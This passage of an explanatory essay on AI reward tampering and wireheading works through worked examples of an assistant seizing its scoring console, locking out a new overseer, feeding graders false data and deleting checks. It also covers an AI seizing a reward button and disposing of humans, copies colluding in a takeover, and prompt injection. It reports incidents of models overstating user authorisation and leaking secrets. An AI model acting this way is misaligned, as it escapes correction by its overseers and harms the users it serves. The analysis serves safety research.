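The only change is the subscript on Θ. This agent, which we can call a current-function agent, scores every future state by the reward function it has now, even if it expects to have a different one by then. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on "Gödel machines", programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function.

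Abram Demski compares the difference between a standard agent and a current-function agent to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. A standard agent's goal mentions the reward function through a description, such as "the function in the scoring module", and the agent tries to get a high number from whatever function fits that description. A current-function agent uses the function to judge possible futures. In the terms introduced for the sailor and his captain, the standard agent's goal is *de dicto*, so replacing the function changes what counts as success.

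Hibbard (2013) gives a human example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He avoids methamphetamine because he values his health and the people close to him, and he foresees that he would stop valuing them if he became addicted. He doesn't count the satisfaction he would feel as an addict in the drug's favour.

### Ten days at the console

Suppose the scoring software divides Alice's scores by ten, so that each day's reward is between 0 and 1, and the assistant plans ten days ahead. Honest bookkeeping earns 0.8 a day, or 8 in all. Taking over the console takes the whole first day and earns nothing that day. The takeover succeeds with probability p, and the assistant then gives itself 1 on each of the other nine days. If the takeover fails, the company shuts the assistant out and it earns nothing more.

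A standard agent compares 8 with 9p. It will tamper if

9p > 8, or p > 8/9 ≈ 0.89.

A current-function agent scores each possible future by Alice's present standard. Suppose that standard gives 0 to a day when nobody keeps the books, whatever number the console displays. Then tampering is worth 0, even if it is certain to succeed, and honest work is still worth 8.

The standard agent's threshold depends on the circumstances. Over n days, it tampers when p exceeds 0.8n/(n − 1). That is 1 for five days, so an agent that plans only five days ahead never tampers. For a hundred days it is about 0.81. A milder penalty for failure also lowers the threshold. If the assistant could go back to honest work after a failed attempt, losing only the first day, tampering over ten days would be worth

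9p + 7.2(1 − p) = 7.2 + 1.8p,

which exceeds 8 once p is above about 0.44. More generous scores have the opposite effect. If honest work earned 0.9 a day, even a certain takeover would only equal it.

The company can therefore deter a standard agent by guarding the console, punishing failed attempts and rewarding honest work generously. But p is likely to rise as the assistant becomes more capable. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward channel to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may get around most defences. The current-function agent's choice doesn't depend on p, as long as its current function assigns tampering a value of zero.

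### Protecting the function or letting it change

A current-function agent has no reason to inflate its scores, but it may have a reason to resist legitimate changes. Suppose Bob will take over from Alice after the fifth day and wants the books kept differently. The assistant will then work to Bob's standard, and by Alice's standard that work is worth only 0.3 a day. If the assistant foresees this, leaving things alone is worth

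5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 5.5.

If the agent spends the first day locking Bob out of the console, it can work to Alice's standard for the other nine days, which is worth 7.2. So it locks him out, trying to preserve what the company used to want.

The assistant could instead plan as if it would apply Alice's standard for all ten days. Leaving things alone then seems worth 8, so the assistant has no reason to spend a day on a lock. When Bob arrives, it adopts his standard and makes new plans. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-ignoring", because it ignores the time-inconsistency in its aims, and call the agent that locks Bob out "TI-considering".

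They illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself, by stepping on two special tiles that control the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best plan would be for each kind of agent:

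| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it gathers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the special tiles | Rocks |
| Current-function, TI-ignoring | Lets the user correct it and leaves the tiles alone | Diamonds |

The TI-considering agent does not tamper with anything in the ordinary sense, but it protects a reward function that was wrong from the start. The TI-ignoring agent does what the designers want and is open to correction, but if it has no reason to stop Bob from changing its reward function, it has no reason to stop Mallory either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

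They derive these results from diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. However capable an agent is, it can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. The diagrams can therefore rule out a reason to tamper, but they can't prove that one exists.

The missing arrows are assumptions that a real system may violate. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, an agent might want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For a TI-considering agent, another assumption is that the function carries no information about what will happen next. If it did, the agent might change the function just to learn from how the user reacts.

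### Choosing who gives the feedback

If the reward function is a model trained on people's judgements, an agent can change it without touching any code. In an earlier version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues give an example with an expert and a fool. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has truthfully told the agent so, but a fool nearby says "rock" whenever asked. The agent has two actions left and earns a reward of 1 each time it gathers what the most recent feedback recommended. It can always find a rock, but each search for a diamond succeeds only a quarter of the time.

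Looking for diamonds twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Asking the fool earns nothing, but the agent can then gather a rock and earn 1 for certain. A standard agent will therefore ask the fool. An agent that judges both plans by the feedback it already has values the rock at 0 and looks for diamonds.

The fool is the wrong person to fit the description "whoever last gave me feedback", and he fits it only because the agent went to him. He hasn't stolen anything, and he would have been harmless if the agent had stayed away.

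Making the agent uncertain about what people want doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* describes a design that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. The agent has several candidate utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes, and it adjusts their probabilities as it learns. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would have in that future. If the fool's answer would make "rocks are good" more probable, a future in which the agent asks him and then gathers rocks can score highly. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which a value-learning agent has this sort of problem, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

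Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants. Since the fool says "rock" whatever the user wants, his answer is no evidence, and an agent that knows this gains nothing by asking him. But the designers have to specify how reliable each source is. If they give the fool the same credibility as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. It can't discover this error by checking its estimate against what the user wants, because it never observes that directly.

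The other remedy is to have the agent work out what feedback it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. If that policy never goes near the fool, the agent may still meet him, but his answer won't affect the agent's aim because he would not have given it under the safe policy. But the agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if Alice noticed a fault in her criteria only because of the assistant's actual work, the assistant might disregard her attempt to fix them.

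A current-function agent solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. It is easy because the designers have the right function and only need the agent to use it correctly. The hard problem arises when they can't write the function down, for example because they want the agent to satisfy a human. They then have to stop the agent from making the human easier to satisfy. Everitt matches the easy problem to what he calls reward function tampering and the hard problem to what he calls feedback tampering. He doesn't think tampering with the inputs to the reward function fits either.

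### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that stands between an agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program the box to replace what it would have observed with anything it likes. If the reward is part of what the agent observes, the agent can make the box output the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

Let P be the probability that the agent gives to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Programming the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive the full reward of 1 whenever there is no box. So the agent will certainly use the box once

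P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83, a little lower than the 0.89 for the console, mainly because programming the box doesn't take a day's work.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. The first recognises that it has reached its goal by what it observes, so it can use the box to produce those observations. The second tries to predict what it will observe, so it can use the box to make its observations perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from inputs it has made up. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau write these arguments formally, but that they are not complete proofs.

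An agent that has secured its reward in this way may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can alter. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box has the same best plan as an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Its faked reward is already as high as it can be, so the agent can do worse only by losing the ability to fake it. The assistant would be in a similar position after seizing the console. It would need to keep control for another nine days, so it would have a reason to stop the company from taking the console back.

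Scoring by the present function doesn't remove the delusion box problem. Ring and Orseau note that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could use the box. Suppose Alice's scoring program reads a digital copy of the ledger and gives 10 if every column balances. The assistant could leave the program untouched and send it a false copy in which every column balances. Both today's program and tomorrow's would give that copy a 10.

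Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this in their grid world, where the agent can cover parts of its camera's view with pictures of diamonds. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the view partly blinds the agent, which gives it some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera's view with the pictures and still see where it is going.

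Hibbard proposes defining the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its observations. An assistant that knows it has sent a false copy still believes the real ledger is wrong, so it gains nothing by sending one. Everitt and colleagues agree that this can work, provided the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. In their example, a system stores 90% confidence in one possibility and 10% in another as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the same pair might mean the reverse, and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour.

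Majha and colleagues worry that the agent might edit its own beliefs instead. A cleaning robot rewarded for believing that a room is tidy could give itself that belief and leave the mess. In the earlier version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent has no reason to do this if it judges plans by what it now predicts will happen to the room. It would foresee that the room would still be dirty, whatever it later believed. The robot would have a reason to edit its beliefs if its goal were to be confident later that the room is tidy, so the two papers may be describing different agents.

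The agent's model must also be accurate enough. Hibbard correctly replies that inaccurate models cause simpler failures than wireheading, such as shooting yourself because you mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, but this doesn't solve the problem. Demski accepts that a model-based goal solves an easy version of the delusion box, in which the agent knows that the box produces illusions. He thinks a hard version remains because no model is perfect, and an agent's model might not represent some illusions as illusions.

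### Serving a source that the agent has chosen

An agent that wants reward can take over the reward channel and give itself the maximum. An agent with a deferential goal, by contrast, needs someone whose wishes it can serve. If it wants to do what the source of its reward wants, one way to succeed is to find a source that is easy to please.

Suppose the assistant can satisfy Alice's wishes to degree 0.8 each day. It could also have the scoring job transferred to Dan, a contractor who likes whatever he sees and whom it would satisfy completely. If it aims to satisfy the source as much as possible over the next ten days, whoever the source is, the arithmetic is the same as before. If arranging the transfer loses it one day, it will try to install Dan when the chance of success is above 0.89.

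But a goal can be *de dicto* without giving the agent this reason. Suppose a sailor aims at each moment to do what whoever is then captain wants. If the present captain doesn't want a mutiny, he won't start one. He has a reason to replace her with a captain who is easier to obey only if he wants as many orders as possible obeyed over the whole voyage, and counts the next captain's orders equally with hers. Likewise, an assistant that judges its plans by what Alice wants now will leave her in place if she wants to stay, though it may still serve Mallory after a theft. So a description that applies afresh in each situation makes an agent vulnerable to other people's tampering. The agent has a reason to tamper only if it also compares possible futures by how well each would satisfy whatever fits the description in that future.

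The assistant might also install itself as the source. "Do what the source of my reward wants" then becomes "do what I want". If the assistant wants nothing except to do what the source wants, this gives it no guidance. Let v(x) be the value that the assistant gives to an outcome x, and let s(x) be the value that its source gives to x. Pure deference means that

v(x) = s(x).

When Alice is the source, s depends on what she wants, but when the assistant is its own source, s is the same as v. The equation then becomes v(x) = v(x), which is true whatever the assistant values. It could pay every invoice or none and still satisfy the equation. The problem resembles that of Kripke's speaker who uses "Glunk" to refer to the man he calls "Glunk".

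The outcome is different if the assistant has even a slight interest in something else. Let b(x) be the value it places on accurate books, and suppose deference has 99% of the weight:

v(x) = 0.99s(x) + 0.01b(x).

If the assistant becomes its own source, s(x) = v(x), and the equation reduces to v(x) = b(x). An interest that had 1% of the weight under Alice now determines everything the assistant values. This might be harmless when the interest is in accurate books, but the same would happen with any other minor interest left by training. The model is very simple and assumes that what the assistant wants as a source is exactly what it values overall, but it shows why good conduct under Alice is a poor guide to what a deferential agent would do as its own source.

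A deferential assistant might not try to become its own source. While Alice is in charge, the goal may favour her wishes, and she probably doesn't want to be replaced by her software. If the assistant instead looks for the future with the most satisfied source, it can't judge how satisfied it would be as its own source until it has worked out what it would want. Dan's approval is easier to evaluate, and the satisfaction of a program that "wants" only to display a 10 might be easier still, if the assistant counts a program as having wants.

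Demski describes a more elaborate case, in which an agent becomes part of what it is supposed to serve. An AI aims to do what an imaginary human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. The AI can't simulate the society in full, so it reasons about what the society would decide. It concludes that the society would build an exact copy of the AI as part of its research, and that the copy could escape and take control of the deliberations. The copy makes the same decisions as the AI, so the AI can make its real-world task easy by deciding that, in the copy's position, it would take control and produce a verdict that is easy to satisfy.

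The AI affects what satisfies its description of the ideal society merely by deciding what it would do in the copy's place, without anyone changing its code or the description. Demski suggests that the AI should consider only its choices' effects on the real world and ignore any influence they have on its estimate of what it ought to want. He thinks the resemblance to Armstrong's indifferent agents is a promising clue, but he expects the overall picture to be too simple.

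### Whether reference is what fails

The assistant that installs Dan has changed who fits the description, so its goal no longer concerns Alice, the goal's proper object. It is tempting to describe wireheading agents in general the same way.

If an agent simply wants reward, its goal doesn't refer to the wrong thing. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward from the observed reward, which is the one the agent sees after any tampering with its sensors. If Alice types a 3 but the assistant has rigged its input to show a 10, the inner reward is 3 and the observed reward is 10. An assistant that wants a high observed reward has what it wanted, and its goal is still about the same thing as before. The company may regret giving it that goal, but the goal was never about anything else. Similarly, a rat that presses a bar to receive electrical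 brain stimulation hasn't mistaken the stimulation for food.

If the assistant wants a high inner reward, rigging the input doesn't help it. It would rig the input only if it mistook the display for Alice's actual score, which is like mistaking Mallory for Alice.

Another kind of fault occurs when the assistant sends the scoring program a false copy of the ledger. The assistant may know who Alice is, which program is hers and what the real ledger contains. Changing the description of the source wouldn't help, because the source hasn't changed. The program scores whatever copy it receives, even if that copy doesn't match the real ledger. Ring and Orseau write that such an agent "is just doing its job" from its own perspective, even though it probably fails at the task its designers had in mind.

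Even a goal that is firmly about Alice and her present standard doesn't solve the problem, because that standard may be her own judgement, which the assistant can mislead. Suppose the function is "the score Alice gives after reading the monthly statement". The assistant can evaluate its plans with this function, as a current-function agent should, and still find that some plans for misleading her get high scores. It could bury a doubtful invoice on page 40, or praise her criteria just before she applies them. Everitt and colleagues mention a real system that was supposed to grab an object and instead placed its hand so that the object looked grasped to a human observer. The right people were giving the scores, and nobody had tampered with the channel they used. To rule out such tricks, the company would have to specify which of Alice's judgements count, such as those she would make with the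 doubtful invoice in front of her.

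## When another party fits the description

When Mallory steals the console, she comes to fit the description in the bookkeeping assistant's goal without any help from the assistant. Similarly, the people who use the name "Gödel" did nothing to make Schmidt the author of the theorem. Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) describes a design in which this danger is easy to see, because the object of the agent's desire is a button on a wall.

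### How a button press becomes the goal

Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the human brain does. It has a world model and a value function, a learned estimate of how good each situation is. The programmers could connect its reward function to a physical button, so that the AI gets reward whenever someone presses it. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. After a few presses the AI will want more, as a person does after taking the drug a few times.

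It will want the press, rather than something else, because the press is a conspicuous event that always comes just before the reward. Temporal-difference learning, the method Byrnes has in mind, adjusts the value of a situation towards the reward that follows it. In a simplified version, let V be the value of the situation "Alice is pressing the button", r the reward that follows, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. After each press,

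V ← V + α(r − V).

If V starts at 0, r is 1 and α is 0.5, then V is 0.5 after one press, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Situations that lead to a press, such as Alice walking towards the button, then gain value too.

The AI also has to learn how to get the button pressed, but Byrnes doesn't think this would take much practice. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, needed millions of rewards, but a person who has eaten one delicious meal can book another table and work out which bus to take when there are roadworks. An AI with a good world model could plan how to get the button pressed in the same way.

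Byrnes sets several conditions. The AI must already have a good understanding of the world when someone introduces the button. It must then experience some presses, since hearing about the button isn't enough, and it must be able to see them, perhaps on video. Any other source of reward, such as built-in curiosity, must be weaker than the button. Alternatively, the programmers can switch that source off and reset the value function to zero. Finally, whoever has the button must build a record of pressing it as promised.

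With that record, the owner can offer to press the button in exchange for work. In Byrnes's example, the AI gets $100,000 and his promise to press it if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After withdrawing the money, he waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand, and he alone decides what counts. The AI doesn't care about his interests, but if it trusts him and can't get a press any other way, it has good reason to do the job properly.

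The AI would have just as good a reason to work for anyone else who could press the button and whom it trusted to do so. Alice has an advantage over Mallory because the AI has seen Alice keep her promises. But Mallory can start a record of her own by pressing the button a few times in advance.

Byrnes's account of learning makes it unlikely that the AI would want presses from Alice in particular for long, even though she gave it all the early ones. He argues that an AI that started to like other red buttons would soon find them disappointing, because no reward follows when someone presses them. When Mallory presses the real button, the reward does arrive, so the AI would learn by the same process that her presses are as good as Alice's.

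Byrnes finds it hard to predict what the AI would do once it could seize the button. The AI might force people to press the button repeatedly, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. It would probably want to get rid of most or all humans so that they couldn't interfere. He is unsure because the AI chooses each plan using its current value function, which may give odd results in a new kind of situation. Learning corrects the value function only after the AI has acted, and some actions can't be undone.

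He calls the idea a "terrible plan". He does consider using it as a stopgap, with the owner promising the AI button presses in exchange for a better way to align AI. But the AI might write a plan that was convincing but wrong, or find it easier to take the button than to solve the problem. The owner could have a second copy of the AI criticise the first one's plan, but both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so they would have a reason to cooperate against the owner.

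Some readers doubted that the press would remain the goal. One commenter pointed out that addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one. Byrnes answered that people wish to be rid of a drug because they have other drives, which his procedure removes. Another commenter cited an argument that an AI rewarded for putting trash in a can would come to value doing that and would avoid the button. Byrnes agrees that a different set-up could produce this result. He claims only that developers who follow his instructions can make an AI want the press, not that every AI will. He bases this claim on how people and animals learn, not on experiments with AI, so his argument is weak evidence about language models, which are trained differently.

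### Thief, insider, briber and simulator

A thief who takes the whole reward channel, as Mallory does with the console, fits nearly every description of the source of reward. But if the company has noticed the theft and is quietly discarding her scores, she still enters them but no longer decides the reward. An assistant whose goal is to serve whoever decides the reward would be making a mistake if it served her, and it would stop when it found out.

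An insider can change what people do without replacing any of them. Suppose Victor, who works for Alice, edits her page of criteria so that invoices from his cousin's firm need no receipts. Alice doesn't notice and scores by the new page. In Byrnes's example, a dishonest accountant who carried out the year of checks would have similar power. "The person who enters my scores" still correctly picks out Alice. If the assistant wants to do what she wants, it should tell her about the change, because she would object to it. If it only wants high scores, it will pay the cousin. But if its goal is to serve "whoever sets the standard for my work", Victor now satisfies at least part of that description, even though Alice still enters the scores and a guard at the console would see nothing wrong.

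A briber adds a second source of reward and leaves the first one alone. Suppose honest work earns 8 from Alice, and Mallory has secretly arranged to add 3 whenever the assistant pays one of her invoices. Alice discovers such a payment with probability q, and then gives 0. A reward-seeking assistant will take the bribe if

8(1 − q) + 3 > 8, or q < 3/8.

Mallory is a source of reward here, but so is Alice, so "the source of my reward" no longer identifies one person. If Mallory promises the 3 points but can't deliver them, she only seems to be a source. An assistant that believes her is mistaken by its own standards, and the company can correct the mistake by explaining that she can't deliver the points.

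The rival could also be a party that the agent believes is simulating it. Suppose the assistant thinks that somebody in the future will run 99 simulations of its present situation and reward every copy that pays Mallory. The original and the copies have the same evidence. If the assistant thinks it is equally likely to be any of the hundred, it will be 99% confident that it is in a simulation and that the simulator controls its reward. Alex Mallen calls this kind of influence "anthropic capture" in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*.

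Inside a simulation, the simulator would satisfy "whoever decides my reward". But the assistant that keeps the company's books is the original, so Alice decides its reward, although the simulator seems to. If the assistant pays Mallory and Alice gives it a 0, it has lost a bet by its own standard. This differs from the theft, where the assistant gets what it wants from Mallory. The company can lose its money even if no simulator exists, because the assistant only has to believe in one.

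### Agents that are cheap to satisfy

Mallen calls an agent cheaply satisfied if it wouldn't take any substantial risk of losing what it has in order to get more. An AI that wants only a high score on its current task may be like this, and a high score takes almost no resources to give. Mallen regards such AIs as safer than AIs with large ambitions because developers can easily give them what they want, but an adversary can do so too.

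The adversary could be another AI. Mallen imagines many copies of a model that each care only about their own reward, and one copy with a more ambitious goal. That copy could promise the others reward for helping it take over. They might well believe the promise if a takeover looked feasible, because rewarding them afterwards would take so few resources.

Mallen also thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that an AI could respond to somebody who never contacts it. Whoever ends up in power might spend a little on rewarding AIs for past help, whether or not they had promised to. An AI that foresaw this, and expected its developers to lose, would have a reason to help their rivals now. Mallen expects such thoughts to be most tempting when the stakes are highest, because more people would then want to influence the AI's decision.

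There is some evidence that agents will trade a secret for something they need. According to *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the news aggregator Head Topics' account of a hackathon project, coding agents posted a private token in 15% of trials when other agents demanded it in return for help, compared with 2% on an ordinary help forum. The agents wanted help with a bug rather than reward, so this is only loosely relevant to Mallen's argument.

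Developers can respond by satisfying the AI's preferences before another party does. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes giving an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as it isn't caught undermining its developers. He compares the AI to a dog, which when hungry obeys its trainer if the trainer has the only food, but not if there is a spilled stash nearby. A dog that has already eaten has less reason to look for the stash.

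Suppose the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the AI, the developers offer it u for certain, and the AI gives probability c to their keeping their word. A rival offers the full 1, but accepting means losing the developers' payment. If t is the probability that the AI gives to the rival's paying, it will accept when

t > uc.

If the developers offer 0.6 and the AI is 95% sure of them, a rival needs to be only 57% credible. If they offer 0.99, the rival needs to be 94% credible. But if the AI is only 50% sure of its developers, a rival needs to be just under 50% credible, even if the developers offer 0.99.

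The AI's trust therefore matters as much as the developers' generosity, and Mallen expects that trust to be hard to win. Developers can put false beliefs into an AI, so it has grounds to doubt even its memories of past payments. Developers also need to know what the AI wants. Mallen offered the model Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a certain $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In two attempts, it chose the donation once and declined to choose once, and it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Mallen doesn't know how far to believe the denials.

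*Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises a more general objection. A person's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but their desire to improve the world isn't, so their desires as a whole have no limit. An AI with many preferences could easily have one that nobody can satisfy. Mallen accepts that, if an AI has mixed motives, satisfying the easily satisfied motives could leave ambitious ones to determine what the AI does. He also doesn't expect his proposal to restrain an AI far more powerful than humanity.

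Rewarding the AI first mainly guards against bribery. It doesn't help against a thief who has taken control of the rewards along with everything else, and developers can't control what a distant party or a simulator might offer. It also might not work on Byrnes's AI, which might want the button pressed endlessly.

Mallen also suggests training AIs to respond only to incentives that come from their developers. Different people would write reward functions for different copies of the AI in situations that looked identical, and the company would deploy only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. This is meant to guard against bribers and simulators. But the deployed AI could still recognise its developers by a description that a thief can also satisfy, such as "the people who control my training".

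### Planted instructions

Nearly all AI agents take instructions, though many never interact with the person who scores them. Suppose an assistant's goal is to do what its operator asks, meaning the person or company it is supposed to work for. It reads a supplier's email that contains an instruction to pay at once, and it pays. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an outsider plants text in something an agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction.

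The assistant may have mistaken the supplier's words for its operator's, as it might mistake Mallory for Alice. Or it may pick out its operator by a description like "whoever writes text that looks like my operator's". The planted text does look like the operator's, so the supplier fits that description and the assistant has applied it correctly.

A language model receives everything as a single stream of text, in which labels show whether a passage came from the user, an outside document or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent these sources. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

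They then applied the classifier to a harmless conversation about gardening. For one speaker's passages, its average confidence in the right speaker was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with a wrong label. The text's style had the same internal effect as a label, and a stronger one when the two conflicted. In 1,000 test attacks on agents, the planted text succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion about who was speaking was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

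Ye and colleagues interpret this as misperception. They point out that behaviour alone can't show whether a model misperceived the speaker or perceived the speaker correctly and ignored the rule about whom to obey. Their internal measurements are better evidence, but they don't settle what the model's goal is about. The state they found could mean "this is from my user" or "this sounds like my user", just as a frog's response could be to flies or to small, dark flying things. The model is wrong about the planted text under the first meaning but right under the second.

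One way to tell these apart is to see what an agent does when it has a clue that something is wrong. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge. One version also contained a problem that a person looking at the page wouldn't see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document, but solved the extra problem anyway. This fits the view that planted text can satisfy an agent's description of its assignment even when the agent has noticed something odd. But the case is mild, because the operator had asked for complete answers and an honest assistant could reasonably have included one too many.

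Training can also give a model a poor description of whom to obey. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes models trained to put their developers' instructions above a user's. In the training data, certain types of task always came from the developers, and the models learned to obey those tasks whoever set them. When the researchers added examples that broke this connection, the score on one test of resistance rose from 33% to 96%. New examples could correct the description because obeying by type of task sometimes gave the wrong answer, unlike obeying whatever was "labelled good".

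Other errors look more like failures of memory. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six small open models could tell where information had come from. The models were almost perfect when asked about one item at a time, but the pattern of their errors changed after a delay. A model that loses track of who said something may obey the wrong person even if its description of whom to obey is correct.

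Sometimes the agent itself, rather than an impostor, takes the operator's place, apparently without trying to. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects cases in which Anthropic's model Claude treated its own words as its user's. In one, it asked itself whether to save its progress and took the question as the user's approval. Young reports in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that Anthropic's coding agent wrote itself messages under a heading that marked them as a human's, then carried out the requests in them.

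Dwyer first blamed the software around the model for attaching the wrong label, but similar reports about other products made this less certain. If the software is at fault, a model that obeys "whatever carries the user's label" is following its description correctly. If the model misreads a correct label, the mistake is its own. The user would see the same behaviour in both cases, but the remedy would be different.

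An agent may also take people's word that they are authorised, in which case anyone can satisfy the description by claiming to be. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. Through monitoring, the company also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 overstated what its user had authorised in order to get round a restriction.

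Developers can train agents on examples of planted text, but the agents may learn to recognise the examples rather than the speaker. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on each of two collections of successful attacks. The version trained on the larger collection fell for new attacks on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

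They had more success when they used more varied attacks and trained agents to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, though persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks. This check doesn't depend on how authoritative a planted sentence sounds. If the supplier's email tells the assistant to pay, the assistant checks Alice's request and finds that she never asked for the payment. But the assistant must still know which request is Alice's, and if it identifies her request by how the text sounds, an impostor can imitate her.

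## Whether trained models have goals of this kind

So far, the bookkeeping assistant's goal has been chosen to suit each argument. A real model has whatever goals its training produced, if it has any. Researchers disagree about whether training makes a model want reward, want to please whoever supplies the reward, or want neither. Nearly all the experiments concern reward and the programs that assign it, and there is much less evidence about goals to serve a person who fits a description.

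### Whether reward becomes what a system wants

Sceptics argue that training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action. If Alice gives the assistant a 10 for matching a payment to an invoice, the assistant becomes more likely to compare amounts next time. It doesn't become more interested in scores unless a thought about the score helped produce the match.

The same reasoning applies to tampering. An assistant that has never touched the scoring program has never received a reward for touching it, so training hasn't strengthened any tendency to do so. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. No useful bookkeeping assistant learns that way, because it would have to try wiping the company's records.

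By the time the assistant understands that it could take over the console, it may already care about accurate books. Taking over wouldn't make the books more accurate. If the assistant then rewarded itself for idling, further training would make it care less about them, so an assistant that understood its own training would have a reason to leave the console alone. A goal about something the assistant can see should also be easier to learn than a goal about reward, which is rather abstract. The assistant sees invoices, payments and Alice's comments while it works, but the score arrives only after the work is over.

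These arguments count against reward becoming a system's main goal, but they are compatible with a weak interest in reward alongside stronger interests in the things that earn it.

The opposing argument starts from Alice's scoring mistakes, which let an assistant score higher by predicting her scores than by keeping good books. No human scores work exactly according to its quality, so ordinary training contains many such mistakes, and each of them favours an assistant that aims at the score. This can happen even if the assistant has never tampered with anything.

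Language models also learn about reward in pretraining, so thoughts about reward can influence what they do from the start. Training can then strengthen those thoughts like any others. This considerably weakens the first sceptical argument, which applies best to a network that starts with no information about training.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds a reason to expect reward-seeking rather than scheming, where an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer needs some computation that amounts to "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal". If that condition never affects the AI's behavior during training, the extra computation might disappear, leaving an AI that just seeks reward. Mallen thinks it far from certain that either kind of AI will arise.

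The two sides predict different behaviour if the company leaves the scoring program unlocked one night. On the sceptical view, the assistant notices and goes on matching payments. If the assistant has come to want reward, it will set its score to 10, provided it expects to get away with it. The two sides also disagree about what the assistant will do when it knows that Alice's criteria will give a wrong entry a high score. Sceptics expect it to enter the correct figure if it has learned to care about accurate books, and the other side expects it to enter the figure that scores well.

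Most of the evidence from trained models concerns less dramatic behavior, such as writing what a grader likes. A model that does this may never have considered taking over the grader, so the evidence bears only indirectly on wireheading.

### One act with three explanations

Training often produces an aim that nobody intended, and that aim need not involve reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of to get the coin. Similarly, a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. Running right looks like a habit that happened to earn reward, and neither result gives any reason to think that the system represented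 its reward.

Misconduct by language models is harder to classify. Suppose an assistant has to write a small program that reconciles two accounts, and an automatic grader runs a set of checks on the program. The assistant can't get the program to pass one of the checks, so it deletes that check.

An assistant that deletes a difficult check could be acting out of habit, if such deletions went along with high scores in training. Its goal might instead be to finish the task by any means. Or its goal might be to get a high score from whatever grades its work, and it has worked out that deleting the check would achieve this. Only this last goal picks out its object by a description, "whatever grades its work", so only it raises the problem that the wrong entity could fit the description.

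Information about the grader can help separate these explanations. Suppose the assistant learns that the grader now gives a 0 to any program with a missing check. If the assistant wants a high score, it should stop deleting checks. If it deletes them out of habit, or wants only to finish the job, it will probably continue. The test is imperfect, because an assistant might also take the new rule as a sign that the company dislikes missing checks, and stop for the company's sake.

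### Models that think about their graders

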